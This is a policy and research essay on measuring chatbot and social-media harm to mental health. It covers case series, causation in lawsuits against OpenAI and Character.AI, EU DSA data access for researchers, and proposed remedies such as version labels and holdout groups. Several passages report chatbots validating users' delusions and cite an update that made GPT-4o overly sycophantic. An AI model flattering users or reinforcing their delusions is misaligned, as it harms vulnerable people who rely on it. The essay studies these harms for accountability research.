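The series has no comparison group, so it cannot show that harm is more common among chatbot users than among similar people who don't use chatbots. According to the paper, 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If 20 in 100,000 people had a first psychotic episode each year regardless of chatbots, 180,000 of those users would have one each year. A support group could easily find 185 such accounts even if ChatGPT were harmless. It could also find only 185 if ChatGPT had harmed many thousands of people, because most people have never heard of the form.

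Of the 102 accounts that clearly involved delusions, 50 described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. But as with the 19 donated chat logs, there is no comparable figure for similar users who stayed well. The paper treats its findings as an early signal and makes no claim about cause or prevalence.

Of the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. The researchers note that ChatGPT gained memory across chats in April, the same month OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The overlap is worth investigating, but some clustering would probably have appeared even without these changes, because the form opened in August 2025, people tend to report recent events, and those harmed late in the year had less time to report it.

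### Judging cases one at a time

Drug-safety reviewers face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. They ask when the illness began, whether it varied with the dose, whether it improved after the patient stopped, whether it returned when the patient resumed, and what else could explain it. These questions work well for a rash that appears within days and fades once the drug has left the body. Reviewers can then compare the same patient on and off the drug, as in Holland's light-switch example.

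Timing is a weak test of whether a chatbot caused someone's harm. The harm has to start after the person begins using the chatbot, but the median length of use was 12 months in the 64 accounts that reported it. Almost any new illness during that year would pass the test. Psychosis can also develop for months before a family notices, and its early stages might have drawn the person to the chatbot.

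The amount of use is hard to interpret because users choose it themselves. The raters found intensive use in 42 of the 185 accounts, meaning use during most waking hours or repeated sessions that ran for at least eight hours or overnight. Such use could be a cause of the illness or a symptom of it, since someone in a manic episode who barely sleeps has more hours to chat.

Someone who improves after they stop using a chatbot may be responding to treatment, since people often stop because they have entered hospital. If they don't improve, the chatbot may still have contributed, because a delusion can outlast the conversations that reinforced it. Reviewers cannot compare symptoms before and after stopping when the person has died by suicide.

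The best evidence that a chatbot harmed a particular person would be symptoms that returned each time they resumed using it. This evidence would be stronger if they resumed for a reason unrelated to their mood, such as getting a phone repaired, because otherwise a relapse might have led them back to the chatbot. Researchers could not ethically ask someone who has recovered from delusions to resume use, but they might find cases where people already did so in dated chat logs and medical records. The Human Line Project's form for relatives and friends had no questions about stopping or resuming use.

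Other possible causes are common in these cases. More than half of the first-hand accounts (54.7%) mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. So did 8.9% of the second-hand accounts, though the form for those did not ask about diagnoses. An earlier illness could explain the harm, but the chatbot may still have contributed, so lawyers fight over how much jurors should hear about a plaintiff's life. In the California social media cases, the two sides disputed whether to tell jurors about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

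### General and specific causation

When a plaintiff blames a product for an illness, US courts usually require proof of both general causation, meaning that the product can cause this kind of harm in people, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this plaintiff's harm. Plaintiffs typically use population studies to prove the first and an expert who weighs the other possible causes to prove the second.

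A relative risk above 2 can link an average effect to one person's harm. The chatbot trials run so far by Zhao, Guingrich and the OpenAI–MIT team were far too small to estimate a relative risk for suicide or psychosis, so plaintiffs have to rely more on transcripts, medical histories and expert opinion. The counterfactual still matters under the "substantial factor" test that KGM's jury applied, because in California a factor generally does not count as substantial if the same harm would have happened without it.

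The lower bound on PN also depends on the baseline. In the earlier example, 1.8% of people had a crisis with the current chatbot, 2.0% with no chatbot and 1.5% with a safer design. The lower bound is zero if the baseline is no chatbot, and (1.8 − 1.5) ÷ 1.8, or 1/6, if it is the safer design. A plaintiff who alleges defective design can use the second comparison.

OpenAI has made two arguments about Raine's death that are in tension. Its claim that ChatGPT did not cause his death is about specific causation. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also argued that his misuse of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death. If his death depended on that misuse, he would have lived without it, and the remaining dispute is about who was responsible. Defendants may plead conflicting alternatives, so this is not an admission.

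### The chatbot lawsuits

At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 cases against OpenAI, including Raine's, so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal issues, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits in San Francisco, and the group expects these suits to join the proceeding, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

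In a separate federal case, the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself alleges that ChatGPT drove him to do so, and a judge allowed the suit to proceed in April, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. States can generally win a deception case without proving that the product caused any particular person's crisis, so these suits may avoid the hardest part of private suits.

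The best-known suit against Character.AI came from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with its chatbots. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the parties settled. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and is seeking a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against a company.

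### What litigation has disclosed

The lawsuits have made public some evidence that researchers could not have obtained otherwise. In the Raine case, that evidence concerns only exposure, and each side chose what to disclose. The school districts' filings about Project Mercury, Meta's unpublished experiment, were more useful for linking exposure to outcomes.

Company records can also supply missing denominators. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a notice from state attorneys general in the case cites records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts. This figure gives some idea of how many users the known cases came from, though it counts accounts rather than people.

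Settlements can keep further evidence out of public view. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled with two plaintiffs during jury selection in November 2026, which ended the second Los Angeles social media trial before jurors heard any testimony. Character.AI's chat records, the main evidence of what its chatbots told users who later came to harm, may now pass to a new owner. The attorneys general want protection for minors and for users' privacy before any sale of the data, according to Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*.

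## What access would make each method reliable

Lawsuits reveal internal evidence only occasionally, and researchers have little say in what is released. To plan a study, they need reliable access. The European Union has gone furthest towards providing it. Tech Policy Press' *In critical condition* calls the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) the only legally mandated framework for access to platform data, though it doubts that the framework is working well.

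### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(12), they can ask the company for data that is already public, such as posts by politicians, and the company decides whether they qualify. Under Article 40(4), they can ask for internal data, such as records of what each user's feed displayed, but a national regulator must first approve them as "vetted researchers" for a particular project.

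Both routes are open to researchers inside and outside the EU, but only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include harm to minors and to people's mental well-being (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, *Open Sesame?*, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for internal data.

1. Researchers apply through an EU website. They must prove that they belong to a research organisation, declare their independence from commercial interests, disclose their funding, justify the data they want, and explain how they will protect it.
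2. The regulator in the company's EU home country, which is usually Ireland, has 80 working days to decide, or longer in justified cases.
3. If the regulator agrees, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets the date and form of access. It can require researchers to work inside a secure computer system.
4. The company can ask for changes on two grounds: that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. Commercial considerations can affect how researchers see the data, but do not automatically justify a refusal.
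5. If the company disagrees with the regulator's ruling, it can propose mediation at its own expense. It can also go to court.

The DSA gives the company 15 days to ask for changes and the regulator another 15 to rule on them, and mediation can add 65 working days. A disputed request could take about seven and a half months, even without an extension or court case. A chatbot could easily change several times while researchers wait. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model partway through Klem and Peters' study.

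### The first requests

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one of the first refusals. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and they applied on 28 October 2025, the day the website opened. The Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven criteria. One failure was clerical, because they had sent proof of their full-time university jobs in a language the regulator does not officially use. Others were more serious, such as not fully justifying the data and period they had requested. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

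Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). By mid-September they had approved none, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) says that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes requesting data, not receiving it.

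Companies have had nothing to challenge in court because there has been no reasoned request. The law firm Matheson expects in its guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, that a company disputing a researcher's right to any data at all may have to appeal quickly under Irish broadcasting law.

Funding is another obstacle. Klinger and colleagues point out that applicants have to document their funding, but funders usually want to know that researchers will get the data before committing money.

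Public data is easier to get, but access still depends heavily on the company's willingness to grant it. Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. In a separate set of 46 applications self-reported by researchers, TikTok approved 11 of 13 and X rejected 11 of 23, according to TooLongDidntRead's *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media Researchers*, a copy of a WIRED story. These figures leave out researchers who never applied.

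In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision bars X from using prices to restrict research, excluding researchers by affiliation or location, or banning scraping (the automated copying of public pages) in its terms. The Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, DW reported. Researchers can also sue. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X, in an interim ruling, to give Democracy Reporting International, a research group, public data about the German election. X contested the order. All of these cases concern public data.

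### Existing results, but no new experiments

Article 40 covers data that a company holds, and does not let researchers order the company to run an experiment. The company can validly object to a request if the data does not exist. For example, researchers cannot use Article 40 to get measurements of users' depression if the company has never made them.

Researchers can ask for the results of experiments the company has already run. The 2025 regulation's examples of data they may request include change logs, records of what individual users saw, and the results of A/B tests, which randomly give users different versions of a product. In principle, they could request the results of a study like Project Mercury, Meta's unpublished experiment on giving up Facebook, if it bore on risks in the EU.

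But researchers have to know what to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Klinger and colleagues find few of these informative, and give the pornography site XNXX's catalogue as a better example than Meta's. Companies can also dispute what "data" means. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the 2025 regulation defines the term, and argues that companies favour limiting it to aggregated, predefined datasets. The average result of an A/B test, for example, could hide harm to users who were already depressed, so researchers would need each participant's assigned version, earlier use and outcome, without the person's name.

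### How much of ChatGPT does the law cover?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which made it the first generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. OpenAI has four months to comply, so from January 2027 vetted researchers should be able to request its data.

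The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. It is therefore unclear whether the new duties cover ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages, which might suggest a narrow reading. But the DSA requires companies to assess risks from a service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for counting the chat function as one.

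The broader reading makes much more sense for research on harm. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) explains that ChatGPT determines automatically when to search. Suppose a man talks to it for two hours about people he believes are following him, and it searches the web once, at turn 12. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI might have to disclose only that exchange, and researchers could not see what led up to it or what followed. They might have no access at all to a conversation about suicide that included no search.

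The legal scholar Tobias Mast considers the designation defensible, but observes in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) that the DSA was written for services that carry other people's content, whereas chatbots also produce their own. The same mismatch affects Article 40(12), which should cover anything public on ChatGPT's interface, but most of what ChatGPT writes appears only in one user's account. Researchers will therefore depend mainly on the slower route for internal data. Companion apps such as Replika remain outside both routes because the Commission has not designated any of them.

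### Britain and the United States

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a scheme to give researchers access to data, but in September 2026 an expert taskforce was still proposing steps towards one. It concluded that researchers face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Companies also resist demands for information from Ofcom, the British regulator. In October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X were challenging its requests, and X called Ofcom's request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*).

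The United States has no equivalent of Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first proposed in 2021, would have required platforms to share data with approved researchers, but Congress has not passed it. Voluntary access has also shrunk. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how X ended free access to its API for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, a year later.

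### Test accounts and terms of service

Researchers who run test accounts often break a platform's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fake profiles to test whether hiring websites discriminate, but feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under that law. The Supreme Court also read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police officer who had misused a database he was allowed to use.

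A company can sue researchers for breach of contract even if collecting its data doesn't count as hacking. In 2022 an appeals court found, at an early stage of the case, that the analytics firm hiQ Labs was probably not hacking when it copied public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake accounts. Research groups have had some success in court. In 2024 a judge dismissed X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had collected posts to study hate speech. But a company can also close researchers' accounts without suing, as Facebook did in 2021 to a New York University team that was gathering political adverts through volunteers' browser extensions.

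In a survey from the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs, 44% of researchers avoided some methods because they were worried about breaching companies' terms. It is hard to estimate how much this has kept researchers from learning, because nobody knows what the audits that never took place would have found.

A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for people who test AI systems, in which companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Companies reasonably worry that attackers would pose as researchers, so the safe harbour could require researchers to register their plans, avoid collecting other people's private data, and report dangerous flaws before publishing them. An independent body would need to decide who qualifies, because a company could otherwise exclude its critics.

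The EU's decision against X gives researchers part of this protection. It stops the company from using its terms to ban scraping. The decision may not help a researcher who poses as a 13-year-old, since running a false account is different from copying a public page.

### Matching access to the failures

The table lists each method's main failure, the access that would do most to fix it, and what researchers still could not learn even with that access.

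| Method | Main failure | Access that would help | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts on feeds | The platform may treat them unlike real users | Research accounts identical to consumer ones | How the content affects people |
| Test conversations with chatbots | The API differs from the app, and versions change silently | Research accounts in the app, with a version label on every reply | How often a bad reply leads to harm |
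| Bots that replay histories | There is no baseline without recommendations | A random group of users whose recommendations are switched off | How earlier recommendations shaped users' tastes |
| Simulated users | Their reactions may be unrealistic | Complete transcripts from consenting users, to test the simulator | How people in crisis would react to untried replies |
| Donated records | Donors differ from other users, and records are incomplete | Complete exports, and the same measures for a random sample of all users | Whether the system caused what the records contain |
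| Outside randomised experiments | Samples are small, and researchers cannot change the model | Random holdout groups, linked to health records | The effect of years of use before the experiment |
| Natural experiments | Changes reach everyone at once, without warning | Advance notice of staged releases | Harms that take longer to appear than the release takes |
| Studies with the company | The baseline can change, and results can stay private | Change logs and a public register of experiments | The effects of designs the company never tries |

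### Version labels and change logs

A version label is a code attached to each reply or feed that changes whenever the company alters the model, instructions, filters or ranking. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies in 30% of test conversations in March and April, and 10% in May and June. A researcher who doesn't know the version changed would report an average of 20%, which describes neither version. With labels, the researcher could report each version's rate and investigate what changed in May. The labels also need to identify which model produced each reply, because two people using ChatGPT on the same day may reach different models.

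Companies object that a detailed log would expose trade secrets and help attackers find weak filters. A public label needs to reveal only that two versions differ. The company could give the details to vetted researchers under confidentiality rules, or deposit a sealed log with a regulator and publish it after a delay. Either arrangement would have helped outsiders assess Meta's emergency changes during the 2020 election study.

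This is probably the easiest remedy, since engineers already need to track versions to fix faults. It would not show which of ten simultaneous changes altered the chatbot's behaviour, so researchers would still need to test the changes separately.

### Research accounts

A company could exempt registered research accounts from bot detection and let researchers reset the system's memory, choose a version, and run many conversations. But if the company knows which accounts belong to researchers, it can also treat them better than ordinary users. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them.

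Researchers could guard against this by running a smaller set of unregistered accounts with the same behaviour. If the two sets received different results, the registered accounts would not be a fair sample of the product. A safe harbour would have to cover the unregistered accounts for this check to work.

Blank accounts are not enough for testing products that adapt to their users. Volunteers could let researchers copy their accounts, including the saved memory, and run tests on the copies. This is more invasive than an ordinary audit because the memory may contain details about a volunteer's health or family. Researchers could keep each copy inside a secure system and delete it after testing. They would learn how the product responds to that person's history, but they would still have to invent the person's next messages.

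### Complete exports

An export would be far more useful if it included the posts a feed showed but the user ignored, the model version that produced each chatbot reply, the contents of the chatbot's memory, and the times of all messages. A standard format would spare researchers from rewriting their software for every service.

More complete exports are also more dangerous. A controlling partner could force someone to download one, and a thief could learn a great deal from it. Companies could delay large downloads, notify the user on every device, and offer a research version that leaves out names and contact details. Where possible, analysing the text on the donor's own device would also protect the friends and relatives it mentions.

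Even a perfect export cannot correct the bias that comes from who donates and which conversations they share. Researchers could measure that bias by giving the company the software they used to classify donated conversations and having an independent operator run it on a random sample of all users' conversations. Suppose the software finds some harmful pattern in 34% of donated conversations and 5% of the random sample. By the formula for donation bias, people were about ten times as likely to donate those conversations as others. The company would only have to release two totals, the number of conversations sampled and the number flagged. The random sample would correct the percentage for donation bias, though mistakes in the software could still distort it.

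### Staged releases and holdout groups

Companies often release a change to some users before others. If they chose the order at random and told researchers in advance, many ordinary updates would become experiments. Researchers could survey volunteers before the change arrived, which they could not do for the removal of GPT-4o.

Boutopoulou reports that Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers, and that the British government expects similar protections. If these reach Britain some months later, researchers who know the dates in advance could compare changes in teenagers' sleep in the two countries.

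Companies may fear that advance notice of a change would help competitors or influence users' behaviour. They could tell only a small group of researchers, in confidence, and give just the date and the kind of change. Releasing a change to users in random order raises a more serious objection, because some users would wait longer for a safety improvement. But if the release takes four weeks anyway, random ordering does not lengthen the average wait.

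A holdout group is a random set of users who keep the old version for months, so that slower effects have time to appear. The ethical objection is harder to answer here, because a company should not withhold a protection that it has good reason to think prevents suicides. Holdouts are easier to defend when a company adds a feature to increase use, such as a more affectionate voice, and nobody knows whether the feature is safe. An ethics board independent of the company could approve each holdout and stop it if harm appeared.

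Users may also object to being part of an experiment. Facebook drew heavy criticism in 2014 after publishing a study in which it had changed the emotional tone of nearly 700,000 people's feeds without asking them. Asking for consent would meet that objection but make the sample less representative.

Holdouts, which keep some users on the old version, would give researchers enough people to detect changes in rare harms. One in a thousand of ChatGPT's search users in the EU is about 159,000 people. If 2.0 in 1,000 had a crisis each year with the old version, comparing that group with an equally large one on the new version would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 2.5 in 1,000. Because both groups would be using the chatbot, the comparison could not show how people would fare without one.

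### Linking use to health

Companies do not know which of their users later entered hospital, and hospitals seldom know which patients used a chatbot. An independent organisation could use coded identifiers to join the two sets of records without sending medical data to the company or chats to doctors. Researchers would work inside a secure system and take out only group totals. The 2025 regulation anticipates combining company data with other sources, but it gives researchers no right to medical records.

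The privacy objection is strongest here, because even with names removed, a leak could expose someone's diagnosis alongside their most private conversations. Many studies could do without the conversations, since a randomised comparison needs only each person's assigned version, the dates and the health outcome. If researchers found a difference, they could ask for the text in a second, smaller study.

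It would be safer for an independent operator to run the secure system than for the company to run it, though it would cost more. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* suggests using the company's own computing environment for some data, and the 2025 regulation requires operators to keep logs of researchers' access. A company that ran the system might therefore see which problems researchers were investigating.

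Asking for consent to the link would reduce the sample. If one in ten people in the two groups of 159,000 agreed, the smallest rise researchers could reliably detect would grow from about 2.5 to about 3.7 crises per 1,000. Researchers would also need to ask for consent before assigning people to versions, because the new version might otherwise affect who agreed.

Health records miss people who never see a doctor, and linking the records to usage data does not remove confounding unless the company assigned product versions to users at random. Even with random assignment, researchers could usually give only a range for the probability that a product caused one person's crisis.

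Companies will also object to the cost. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of what complying with the whole DSA costs one large platform. They range from $150 million (the research arm of a technology industry group) to €260 million a year (the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). Providing data to researchers accounts for only part of that. It would be sensible to require version labels and good exports from small companies too, but to require holdouts and health links only for products with many users or signs of serious harm.

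### Shared reports of harm

Doctors and patients in the United States can report suspected side effects of a medicine to the Food and Drug Administration, which looks for unusual patterns in the reports. No equivalent system covers chatbots. The AI Incident Database, which started in 2020, relies largely on news reports, and support groups, companies and lawyers each hold separate collections of complaints. Starting in July 2027, a California law passed in 2025 will require companion-chatbot companies to report annually how often they refer users to crisis services, but researchers cannot tell from a referral count what happened to the users.

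A shared repository could use a standard drug-safety calculation, the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)].

Here a is the number of reports about one product that mention a particular harm, and b is the number that do not. The letters c and d are the same counts for all other products. If 60 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, and 80 of 800 reports about the others do, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3. Researchers can calculate the ratio without knowing how many people use each product.

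Publicity can distort the ratio. Suppose a newspaper story about delusions and the first chatbot prompts 40 more people to report old cases. The ratio would rise to about 4.2, even though the chatbot had not become more harmful. So a high ratio is a reason to investigate a product, but it cannot establish that the product causes the harm, or how often.

To make the reports more useful, the forms should ask for the product and version, include the questions drug-safety reviewers ask about timing and other causes, and invite the person to share the transcript. Relatives may describe someone who has not consented, so the repository should publish only coded summaries and let approved researchers read the full accounts under secure conditions.

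Companies will worry about false reports and lawsuits. Clinicians could check a sample of reports and remove duplicates, and the law could limit the use of unverified reports as evidence. American aviation offers a precedent for encouraging candour by letting pilots report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. If reports clustered around one version of a chatbot, researchers could use research accounts to test that version while it was still running.
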